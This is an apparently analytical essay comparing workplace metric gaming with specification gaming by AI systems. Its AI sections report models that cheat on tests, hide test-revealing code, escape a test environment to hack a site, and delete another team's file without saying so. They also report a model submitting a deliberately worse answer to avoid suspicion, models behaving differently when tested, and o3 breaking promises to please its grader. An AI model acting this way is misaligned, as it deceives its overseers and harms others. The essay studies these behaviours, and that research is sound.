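| Chicago test scores | School probation, pupils' promotion | Teachers handled the answer sheets | Stakes rose from 1996 | Within four years | False gains in some classes | Adversarial |
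| New York exam scores | Students' graduation | Students' own schools | Marking moved elsewhere | Unknown | Helped weaker students, hurt stronger ones | Adversarial, from kindness |
| Emergency waits | Fines, managers' jobs | Hospitals | Nothing in the period studied | No earlier data | Fewer deaths, placeholder admissions | Adversarial, with real gains |
| Ambulance response times | Published ratings, managers' jobs | Ambulance trusts | Star ratings began | Within about three years | Faster responses, some false times | Adversarial, with real gains |
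| Quarterly software sales | Commission | Company | Commission rate rose with sales | Every quarter | 6% to 8% of revenue lost | Adversarial |
| Freelancers' private scores | Future work | Clients | Platform published the scores | At once | Less informative scores | Fits badly |
| AI queries | Warnings, fines | Software | Quota introduced, then halved | Within months | Sales rose after the quota fell | Causal and adversarial |
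| AI tokens | Standing, feared reviews | Software | Employees built leaderboards | Unknown | Unmeasured | Adversarial |
| Truckers' driving hours | Citations | Devices instead of drivers | Devices became mandatory | Within months | No clear gain in safety | Fits badly |
| Patent applications completed | Appraisals | Patent office | Promotion cut the time allowed | After promotion | More weak patents | Fits badly |
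| Warehouse pick rate | Write-ups, dismissal | Scanners | Write-ups stopped, then resumed | Unclear | Possibly more injuries | Perhaps extremal |
| Wells Fargo's cross-sell metric | Bonuses, jobs | The bank | Sales goals rose | Known inside by 2002 | Customers paid improper fees | Adversarial |
| Van drivers' safety scores | Contractors' bonuses | App, while logged in | Unknown | Unknown | Fast driving off the record | Adversarial |
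| New York drivers' utilization | Companies' pay costs | The companies | Lockouts began in 2024 | Unknown | Lower pay for some drivers | Adversarial |
| Indian teachers' attendance | Pay | Tamper-proof cameras | Pay began to depend on it | Not observed | Pupils' scores rose | None apparent |

### Assigning the mechanisms

Most of the cases are adversarial, because bankers, teachers, contractors and ride-hailing companies all manipulated a number for their own reasons. But we can infer little about the damage from that label, since English hospitals' response to the four-hour target also saved lives.

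Counts of AI use probably fail through both causal and adversarial Goodhart. When use is voluntary, people mostly turn to a tool for tasks it helps with, so a high count may go with high output. A quota raises the count without giving anyone more such tasks. This is causal Goodhart, because the count was a result of useful work and not its cause. It would happen if an employee at the Chinese device company thought up 50 sincere questions whose answers she did not need. If she pasted the same question 50 times, that would be adversarial Goodhart.

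The evidence for the adversarial part is better, because most of the queries that disappeared when the company halved its quota were repeated or off-task. Gong and colleagues also found that people who had tried the assistant before there was a quota cut these queries too, so the quota had led even willing users to pad their counts.

The causal part is closer to a conjecture. Voluntary use lasted only a month at that company, too short a time to establish that counts tracked output before the quota. After the quota fell from 220 queries to 110, the share of active employees who finished more than 10% above it rose from 5% to 25%. Their counts may have begun to depend more on how much they needed the tool, but a lower quota is also easier to exceed.

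Call-time targets can fail in the same two ways. The failure is causal when slower agents just hurry, and adversarial when they hang up on callers.

Pick rates past a safe pace may be a case of extremal Goodhart, but only if the link between speed and harm changes at high speed. Amazon's Project Elderwand produced evidence for and against such a change. Its limit on movements per shift implies a turning point, but it also estimated how much each additional 100 items raised the risk of injury. If that increase is constant, Amazon could have estimated the harm of a faster pace from ordinary shifts, and the injuries would be a side effect of speed with no threshold above which the risk rises faster.

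Choosing workers by noisy ratings is a case of regressional Goodhart. Suppose a platform drops drivers whose last 100 ratings average below 4.6, and a driver has an 8% chance of a one-star rating on each trip and otherwise gets five stars. Her long-run average is 4.68, which is above the cutoff. But in a given 100 trips, she has about an 18% chance of getting 11 or more one-star ratings, which would put her average below 4.6 and end her account. This error exists from the first day, so it is not degradation.

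Demski and Garrabrant expected adversarial failures to appear last as pressure on a metric rises. The workplace cases do not fit that order well. Amazon's engineers inflated their token counts under very light pressure, with no official stakes. People who see and understand a metric can game it before an employer pushes it to extreme values.

### Where the four types fit badly

Output restriction is the hardest case to classify. The piece counts of Donald Roy's machinists still tracked production, but the company wrongly inferred how fast the men could work from how fast they did work. This can be called adversarial, although Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme mostly describes agents who push a metric up, and these men held it down. Job-training centres may have had a similar motive. Heckman and colleagues suggest that the government's wish to show continuous improvement gave centres a reason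 to start low.

"Adversary" is also a poor description of raters who lower their standards, for a different reason. The freelancers' clients were being kind to the people they scored, and gained little from a higher score themselves except an easier conscience. They also changed what a given score meant, whereas an employee who pads her queries doesn't change what counts as a query.

The four types also have no natural place for honest effort that shifts from unmeasured to measured work. Electronic logs made truckers' records a better measure of their hours but apparently a worse proxy for safety, because some drivers sped to make up the time. Patent examiners with less time per application did not fake anything either.

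Courty and Marschke's chapter sorts responses by how much they harm the organisation, which suits these cases better. *Accounting manipulation* changes only the record, as when a control room moves a late ambulance call to another category. *Gaming*, which they define more narrowly than usual, also wastes resources, as pointless AI queries do. *Marginal misallocation* is useful work done in place of more useful work, as when a salesperson makes an extra visit to a pharmacy when a doctor needed one.

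The remedies differ too. An employer who knows how much manipulation inflates a figure can correct for it, but wasteful gaming has to stop, and misallocation calls for additional measures or a supervisor's judgement. However, the same act can fall into different categories. Courty and Marschke had to show that delaying case closures harmed trainees before they could call it gaming.

### What makes a metric more likely to degrade

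Of the explanations for why metrics degrade, high stakes have the best causal support. Cheating in Chicago rose in weak classes when penalties rose, ambulance trusts improved most on the standards that managers could lose their jobs for missing, and clients inflated private scores once the scores could hurt a freelancer. Comparing companies would probably understate the effect, because employers may attach the lowest stakes to the metrics that are easiest to game. Heckman and colleagues cite research on car dealerships in which employers gave less weight to measures that distorted managers' behaviour. Workers may still game a metric with low official stakes if they suspect that the real stakes are higher.

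There is also good evidence that unmeasured work suffers when it competes with measured work. Patent examiners granted more weak patents after a promotion gave them less time for review, and pharmaceutical salespeople neglected doctors when commission replaced a quota. Both studies compared the same people or company before and after the change, though other things changed as well. The study of electronic logs also had a comparison group of carriers that already used the devices.

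Ease of faking is harder to separate from who keeps the records. When New York stopped letting schools mark their own students' exams, the spike in scores at the pass mark disappeared. The reform put the records out of teachers' reach and also made faking much harder, so either change could explain the result. The AI cases suggest that ease of faking matters more, because employees could not alter the software's counts of queries and tokens but could easily raise them by generating more activity.

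Thresholds shape how people game a metric. At the device company, the cluster of query counts moved when the quota did. The pharmaceutical salespeople shifted fewer orders between quarters after their quota bonus ended, though they neglected other work more. A measurement date known in advance works like a threshold in time. Courty and Marschke propose checking trainees' employment on a random day within a long window, so that centres would have to keep people in work throughout.

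Only examples support the idea that counts of inputs degrade faster than measures of outcomes. Queries, an input, were easy to fake, but training centres also raised their trainees' employment rate, an outcome, by 11 points through timing. At the employment agency that Peter Blau studied, counting placements instead of interviews also caused new problems. Inputs may seem worse only because they usually take less effort to produce.

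An employer can't use any of these predictors to judge a new metric with confidence. Courty and Marschke argue that even a strong correlation with the goal doesn't guarantee that a metric will stay reliable, because the correlation dates from before anyone had a reason to game the metric. Caseworkers use the system every day and learn its weak points before its designers in Washington do.

### How fast, and how often?

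Almost all of this evidence concerns whether a metric degrades, not how fast. The clearest evidence on timing comes from the freelancers' private scores, which began to rise as soon as the platform published them. Even those scores were still inflating when the data ended.

How fast a metric degrades also depends on which delay one measures. Workers may find a trick in weeks, while the link to the goal weakens over years and managers take longer still to notice or admit it. Wells Fargo's retail managers knew about the gaming by 2002, but the public learned of it in 2013. The Department of Labor kept its first job-training measure for most of a decade before replacing it. An employer who judged a metric's lifespan by these dates would greatly overestimate it.

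The choice of cases makes metrics look worse than they are. Suppose 1,000 employers each adopt a metric and 50 of the metrics fail badly. If researchers and reporters write about 30% of the failures but only 1% of the others, they will publish 15 failures and nine or ten successes. About 60% of the published cases will be failures, although the true rate is 5%. Economists studied the Indian teachers' cameras to evaluate a programme, not because something had gone wrong, but few of the other cases in the table came to light that way.

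Other biases have the opposite effect, making metrics look more durable than they are. Employers quietly drop some bad metrics after a short trial, before anyone outside can study them. Undetected gaming also makes a bad metric look durable, as Wells Fargo's cross-sell figure looked to investors for years.

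## Comparison with specification gaming by AI systems

Employers seldom have a good measure of the goal, so they rarely find out when more pressure on a metric stops helping. AI researchers can sometimes build a goal that they can measure exactly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and recorded how well the goal was met as they pushed a proxy for it higher.

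### A true score that rises and then falls

Companies train language models partly on people's judgments. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The company then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human preference, and companies use it because asking people about every answer would cost too much.

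In the experiment, a large reward model took the place of the people. It chose between the answers in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. The large model's score served as the goal and a small model's score as the proxy. The researchers then optimized the proxy score in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model step by step so that it writes more of whatever scores well. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

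With both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, this formula fitted the true score *R*:

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the model would normally write. For best-of-*n*, *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. α sets how quickly the true score improves at first, and β sets how quickly that improvement diminishes. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and counts an ordinary unselected answer as zero.

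| Answers to choose from | *d* | True score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from six, but it looks much better by the proxy alone. For reinforcement learning, the formula is *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*), which also rises and then falls, but more slowly.

Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score began to fall later. In the example, halving β would double both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. A larger language model did not make the problem worse, as its true score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's.

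The researchers think extremal Goodhart was the main cause of the fall in the true score. For example, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, because they were usually better in its training data, and keep scoring them higher past the length at which they stop improving. Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall, because with ordinary noise alone the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would keep rising.

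"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" says that adversarial Goodhart was not expected in its experiment, because the language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. It warns that its formulas might fail for more capable models. The experiment also leaves out a source of error in real training, because it treated the large reward model's choices as correct by definition, while people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good.

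### How often current models cheat

More capable models game their tests in ways that look much more like adversarial Goodhart. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes them as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 reports, one from the nonprofit evaluator METR, as evidence that reward hacking was already common on coding tasks. It also describes METR's later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up.

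Cheating can greatly inflate a model's apparent ability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. When not warned against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Anyone relying on the pass rate would have overestimated the models' ability by more than half.

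In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested on similar tasks. Most of the models would not admit it when asked. The finding shows that each model cheated at least once but not how often, and rates differ enormously.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's own tests, reports how often AI agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists the lowest and highest rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 4.1%, while Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The rates for Google's two models differed almost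 eightfold, so training capable models does not inevitably lead to heavy cheating.

An average over scenarios can mislead in both directions. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score only 4%, which would falsely reassure a customer whose work resembles that one scenario. Gray Swan also uses a broad definition of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent did free up the space, so the harm is closer to a negative side effect than to a faked score.

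InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

### Training a model to please its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, to change their beliefs. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

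Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers repeated this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
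|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version did what it inferred the grader would prefer, even when it inferred that its developers would prefer the opposite. The trend also appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The versions differed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, so the later versions probably had not just become more responsive to whatever they had read.

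Donald Roy could not test whether fear of rate cuts made his fellow machinists limit their output, because he could not remove the fear. Researchers can change a model's belief and run the same task again. This method is imperfect because the documents used to change the belief probably made honesty more prominent in both copies of the model, but it identifies a cause more directly than most studies of workers can.

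The result may not apply to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little training of the relevant kind, or o3's training may have been unusual. One failed replication on a different model can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is a good reason not to treat grader-pleasing as a general consequence of reinforcement learning.

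Several researchers are trying to work out when training favours specification gaming. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies George Price's equation for natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency from one round to the next equals the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by the average reward. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 looks for a way around the test and earns a reward of 1, while ordinary attempts earn 0.5. If each attempt has successors in proportion to its reward, the trick becomes about twice as common each round while it is rare. After ten rounds, about half of all attempts use it.

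The equation does not require the trait to cause the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training can spread a trait that is not part of the reward criteria, because the trait happens to accompany successful attempts. A warehouse that dismisses its slowest pickers may similarly end up with staff who seldom report injuries, even though no one selected them for that.

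Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the different pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A narrow habit, such as writing long answers, earns reward only on some tasks, but working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward on all of them. This is plausible, though a toy model can only show that its conclusion follows from its assumptions.

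Cheating learned in training may also spread to other behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite work including a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that training a model on blatant reward hacking makes it misbehave on prompts unlike those it trained on. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 with a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also found that training an open model to hack its tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

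### Where workers and models behave alike

Workers and AI models both find easier substitutes for the task. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a built-in loophole, one of which was a flawed proxy metric. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. An employee who pastes the same question into an AI assistant 50 times is using the same kind of shortcut. In both cases, the metric's designer had assumed that people or models could get a high score only by doing the work.

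Sometimes the designer rewards the wrong thing from the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's real goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Companies that ranked engineers by the tokens they used likewise treated a means to better software as the goal.

The unmeasured part of the job suffers in both settings. The o3 versions broke promises in order to finish tasks, much as pharmaceutical salespeople on commission neglected visits to doctors. But the economists explain the salespeople's neglect by their limited time and effort. The o3 versions may have had enough of both and still neglected honesty, because honesty prevented them from finishing the task. Truckers are a closer comparison, because they could not both obey the speed limit and make up the hours they had lost.

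Blocking one kind of gaming can also encourage another. When Kouremetis tested stricter instructions, the models' overall rate of cheating fell sharply, but the cheating that remained shifted from searching the internet for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure. Truckers who could no longer falsify their hours likewise committed more driving violations. In both cases, the total amount of offending matters most.

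Greater pressure tends to produce more gaming, but "pressure" has two meanings. For workers it usually means higher stakes, such as probation for a school if its pupils fail. For a model it means more optimisation, through further training or selection from more attempts. A model can therefore be under intense pressure on a task with nothing at stake for anybody.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a common warning that cheating on such tasks is a bad sign for settings where the stakes are higher. That may be right, but the workplace evidence gives it little support. A teacher cheats more when the stakes rise because the teacher has more to lose. When a model is used by a hospital rather than a hobbyist, the stakes rise for the patients, and the model won't necessarily respond to that at all.

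### Stopping early and lowering a quota

When the Chinese device company halved its quota for AI queries, most of the queries that disappeared were worthless. Gao and colleagues similarly added a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, which had much the same effect on the true score as stopping the training early. In the invented example, choosing from 150 answers instead of 22,000 would raise the true score by a third and use less than a hundredth of the computation.

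Both measures remove pressure that has stopped being useful, but neither improves the metric itself. At any given distance from the original model, the true score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though the researchers say this may depend on their settings. Even with the lower quota, some employees padded their queries to reach it.

Workers and AI systems differ in what happens once the gaming has begun. Employees had a reason to stop near the quota, because further queries took time and earned them nothing. Nothing comparable limits an optimisation process, so the developer has to stop it. The developer can also restore a copy saved before the gaming began, whereas an employer can't return staff to the state they were in before they learned to pad their queries.

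The company's employees changed their behaviour within months of the announcement, but easing the pressure on a model that has already trained too far does not undo what it has learned. In the experiment, the late version of o3 broke its promises even though it was no longer being rewarded for pleasing a grader. Lowering a target can therefore correct gaming that workers have already begun, whereas stopping a model's training early mainly prevents gaming from developing.

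Employers can also replace a metric before people have learned all its weak points, and developers can do the same by collecting new human judgments and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add β*d* ln *k* to the true score. Going from one round to four would help as much as going from four to 16. They derived this result from their formula but did not test it, and the derivation assumes that each new reward model is as hard to exploit as the last.

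### What workers bring to the job

A warehouse picker already has goals, such as paying rent and avoiding back injury, before she hears about her pick rate, and the rate gives her a new way to pursue them. Training, by contrast, shapes an AI model's dispositions themselves. If the warehouse drops a bad metric, the picker no longer has a reason to game it, and her other values remain. A model trained on a bad metric may keep both the trick it learned and a tendency to look for others, even after the metric is dropped.

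Workers also tire, worry about being caught and care what colleagues think of them. The model of the claims clerk represents all this as a rising cost of gaming. A language model doesn't tire, and its extra attempts use the developer's computers. Unless training has taught it some restraint, nothing deters it more from the hundredth trick than from the first. The low cheating rates of the best models in Gray Swan's tests suggest that developers can instil something that works like a norm, though a test of behaviour can't show what that something is.

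This helps to explain why workers' results so often cluster just past a threshold. A courier who has earned her bonus goes home. Training on a continuous score keeps pushing a model towards higher scores, which is how Gao's models passed the peak. If the reward is only pass or fail, improving beyond a pass earns nothing more, but the model still has no inherent tendency to save effort.

Workers can complain, bargain and quit. Their complaints led the device company to lower its quota, and parents in Asnières-sur-Seine helped design the fine for late pickups. When many people resign or file grievances, an employer learns that something is wrong with a target, even if the figures look good. AI systems don't resign, so their developers have to look for the problem themselves.

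Models can also search far more widely than people. A manager might choose the best of 50 pickers, while Gao and colleagues chose the best of up to 60,000 answers to a single question. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's selection model, that means keeping only the top 0.002%, where rare, very large errors in the metric matter most. In their worst case, the worst options have the most extreme errors, and ever stricter selection makes the average result worse without limit. They construct this case to show that it is possible and don't claim it is typical. An employer who chooses among a few dozen people will seldom reach the range where this case could matter.

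If a model learns a trick in training, every copy has it on the day of release. One factory worker's faster way to apply barcode stickers has to pass from person to person, and some colleagues will never hear about it or will refuse to use it. Whistleblowers exposed the falsified ambulance times, but identical copies of a model are less likely than human colleagues to disagree about whether to report something. However, a developer who finds the trick can correct every copy with one update.

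The same point limits a resemblance between training and platform work. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes customers giving the next job to the AI agent that completed the last one, and platforms cutting off an agent that breaks a rule. Delivery platforms treat couriers in much the same way. But a platform that removes a dishonest courier may get an honest replacement, while replacing a dishonest agent with another copy of it changes nothing.

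### Models as strategic workers

These differences would matter less if models had begun to reason about their graders as workers reason about their bosses. A program that learned to pass forever in a game of Go did so without any awareness of being scored. Højmark and colleagues report that, in tests designed to reveal reasoning about the grader, their two main versions of o3 wrote about it in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so in some transcripts the models acted on the grader's preferences without mentioning them.

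Current models also adjust to scrutiny. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic documented a version of Claude Mythos that accessed the correct answers for a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The men in the bank wiring room also reported less than they had produced on good days. In one of the researchers' own experiments, GPT-5.5 recognised that it was being tested and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. Workers in the Chinese phone factory similarly returned to the official method whenever a manager came near.

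In both settings, beliefs about a metric can matter more than the official rules. Amazon's engineers inflated their token counts despite the company's assurances. The o3 versions changed their behaviour because of a grader that existed only in invented documents. A developer who assures a model that nobody will score its answers may therefore have the same trouble being believed as Amazon did.

The comparison works well for how models respond to what they believe, but less well for why they respond that way. An engineer games a metric to get a bonus or keep a job. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the score for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to itself, but they can't tell with their method which kind they have found. Only the second kind resembles an ordinary worker. The first is closer to the operators Michael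 Burawoy knew, who enjoyed beating the rate as a game, though those operators had lives outside the factory. Redwood Research describes current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, which suggests that many models are not pursuing a stable plan.

### Which workplace findings carry over

The table sorts the main findings by how well they apply to AI systems. Findings marked "perhaps" have some support from AI experiments, but the mechanism may be different.

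| Finding from workplaces | Applies to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rising score can hide a falling result | Yes | Gao and colleagues measured both |
| A second, independent record exposes gaming | Yes | An audit separated honest solutions from cheated passes |
| People game a metric more when faking is easy | Probably | Models often exploit loopholes, but few studies vary the difficulty |
| Unmeasured work suffers | Yes | Models broke promises and deleted a colleague's file to finish tasks |
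| Blocking one trick encourages others | Probably | Cheating shifted towards the test's infrastructure |
| More pressure produces more gaming | Often | True of o3, but not found in Olmo |
| Secret formulas discourage gaming | Perhaps | Some models can uncover hidden tests |
| Threats deter gaming | Perhaps | Warnings reduced cheating in most models but increased it in a few |
| Incentives crowd out good motives | Perhaps | Learned cheating can spread to other behaviour |
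| Workers hold back for fear of higher targets | Perhaps | A model has hidden its ability, but to avoid suspicion |
| Effort drops once workers reach a target | Mostly not | Models do not tire or value free time |
| Bad targets cause injuries and resignations | No | Models have no bodies to strain and cannot quit |

Independent checks are the most useful finding to apply to AI systems, but they need more protection there than in a school. Teachers in Chicago could not get at the second exam once trained staff were guarding the answer sheets. An AI agent with access to a computer may find the hidden tests, as METR saw, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. The freelancers Hatim Rahman studied never discovered how their platform scored them, but a capable model might, so secrecy would be less safe with AI than their experience suggests.

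Warnings also work differently on models than on people. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions Kouremetis tested, which threatened automatic failure. This large drop is at odds with the article's claim that the models cheated "regardless of the prompts". But four of the 22 models cheated more after a warning. The day-care fine in Haifa also backfired, perhaps because parents learned from it how mild the penalty was. With models, a list of forbidden tricks might instead prompt them to try those tricks, though the overall result does not establish this.

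Crowding out has the least certain counterpart in AI systems. A packer who stops checking parcels after a bonus ends may have concluded that nobody values careful work, and a model that cheats on new tasks after learning to hack its tests may have drawn a similar lesson about what its trainers want. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, fits this reading. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable, so exploiting it no longer conflicts with the model's instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that this can reduce the spread of misbehaviour but can still have undesirable effects. An employer could hardly do the same, because clerks who were told that fake claims are acceptable would submit more of them and the insurer would have to pay.

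Rates of gaming do not carry over from workers to AI systems, or from one model to another. The rate of cheating among Chicago teachers can't be used to predict how often a coding agent will cheat, and Gray Swan's rates of 0.8% and 62.8% came from different models given the same scenarios. Anyone who wants to know how often a particular model games a particular metric has to measure it, and do so again when the developer releases a new version.

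## Resistance to an unfair measure or misalignment

AI researchers often call a model misaligned when it cheats on a test, and the term also seems to fit a picker who manipulates her pick rate, though she may have good reasons to reject the measure. Suppose a picker with a sore back rests for five minutes every hour and logs the time as a conveyor jam so that the software won't count her as idle. This can be read as misalignment, because she is departing from her employer's goal, or as resistance, because she is correcting a measure that treats necessary rest as idleness or protecting herself from a target that is unsafe or that she never agreed to.

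### The case for misalignment

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the two could align their interests perfectly if they shared all the relevant information and could write and enforce any agreement for free. In practice, the agent often knows things the principal doesn't. The picker knows whether the conveyor jammed, but her supervisor has only her log. The picker uses that advantage to take time the retailer has not agreed to give her.

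Gaming a metric often harms other people. Wells Fargo's customers paid improper fees because bankers had to meet sales goals. Honest colleagues also suffer when an employer ranks workers against each other. For example, a warehouse might write up the slowest five of its 100 pickers each week. If two of those five inflate their rates enough to escape, two honest pickers get written up instead, though they worked just as they had before.

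Workers are also poor judges of their own targets, because they benefit from deciding that a target is unfair. Secret resistance hides the evidence that could get a bad target changed. If every picker with a sore back falsely logs a jammed conveyor, the retailer will send a mechanic and leave the target alone.

### The case for resistance

A worker who works around a metric may still be serving the goal behind it. The Chinese phone workers who hid their faster methods from managers were still serving the company's goal. The Amazon worker who entered a code while training a colleague was making her record more accurate.

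In other cases the employer's target is itself the problem. A retailer that hires a picker buys her time and effort, but not the right to injure her. Amazon's Project Elderwand estimated a safe limit on movements per shift, and the average picker exceeded it. A picker who slowed down to stay under that limit would be departing from Amazon's target for a reason supported by the company's own research.

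Whether workers consented to the measure also matters. People usually accept a job before they have seen how the employer will score them, and the employer can change the score later without asking. A worker who dislikes the new score can quit, but that is not much of a choice if she needs the job to pay her rent. Employers also withhold information from workers when pay is at issue, so Donald Roy's machinists could say that slowing down for a time study was only bargaining.

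This defence has limits. If the picker needs 40 minutes of rest in a shift for her back but logs 90 minutes of jams, the other 50 minutes do not correct any unfairness in the measure.

### Who pays for defences against gaming

An employer that suspects gaming may respond by raising its standard. To measure how this affects people who deserved to pass, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define a rule's *social burden* as the average effort or money a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted. They prove that, under fairly broad assumptions, any rule that is more accurate than one that ignores gaming also imposes a larger social burden.

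Suppose a platform reserves its best shifts for couriers who are probably reliable. It gives each courier a score equal to the percentage chance that she is reliable, so without gaming the best cutoff is 50. Couriers can raise their scores artificially at a cost of $2 a point, and the shifts are worth $40 to them, so each will buy up to 20 points. Anyone who starts at 30 or above can reach 50. If the platform raises the cutoff to 70, only couriers who start at 50 or above will pay to reach it, and the platform's decisions are as accurate as they were before anyone gamed the score.

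But a reliable courier who starts at 55 used to qualify without gaming the score. Now she has to spend $30 to gain 15 points, which does nothing for customers, or lose the shifts. A cutoff of 60 would let in some unreliable couriers but cost her only $10. Milli and colleagues expect the right choice will usually lie between ignoring gaming and defending against it as strictly as possible.

The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose another reliable courier starts at 55, but each point costs her $4, perhaps because she has less free time. Reaching 70 would cost her $60, more than the shifts are worth, so she gives up. A higher cutoff also widens the gap between groups if the qualified members of one group start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. A lender that raised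 its cutoff to guard against gaming would therefore burden creditworthy Black borrowers more than creditworthy white borrowers. This calculation uses an assumed cost for each point, not data on how much borrowers actually game their scores.

The proof also assumes that the cost of gaming is fixed. If better audits raised the cost of each false point to $40, couriers would buy at most one. A cutoff of 51 would then be enough, and the courier who starts at 55 would pay nothing. Making a metric harder to fake can therefore be fairer to honest people than raising the cutoff for everyone, though a reliable courier who starts at 45 misses out either way.

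Temporarily exempting people from a metric does not always help them. Milli and colleagues cite research on universities that let academics delay their tenure decision by a year after events such as childbirth. The policy covered both men and women, but the gap between their tenure rates widened. The suggested reason is that men got more research done during the extra year.

### Meta's AI-use scores and employees on leave

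In July 2026, 26 employees sued Meta in a federal court in California. All 26 had taken protected leave and were among the about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce, that the company was laying off. *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000 layoffs* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports their claim that Meta chose people for layoffs partly by AI-generated rankings and data on token use, without allowing for time on medical or family leave.

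The employees say a performance programme called Checkpoint used AI adoption as its main metric. The suit alleges that many people's scores dropped sharply after a holiday or leave, according to Finet's *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias*. The law firm Holland & Hart's commentary *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* mentions a plaintiff who says her score fell because the system treated her leave as a gap in her AI use instead of excluding it.

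The alleged error is in the number of days the software divides by. Suppose an employee uses AI tools on 80% of the days she works and takes 12 weeks of leave in a 26-week period. If the software divides by the days she worked, her score is 80%. If it divides by every working day in the period, her score is 43%, the same as a colleague who took no leave and used the tools about half as often.

According to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*, the complaint also alleges that an engineer announced, in a post that few people would notice, a programme to record keystrokes, screens and messages, and that at least some teams were not asked for consent.

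Meta denies the claims. CXM World's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions* summarises a sworn declaration by Linh Doan, a human-resources director at Meta. Doan says that business leaders chose whom to lay off using criteria such as job level, skills and past performance ratings, and that the criteria did not include token use or AI adoption. She adds that the monitoring tool started only after the selection was well under way, and that the decision-makers could not see who had taken leave.

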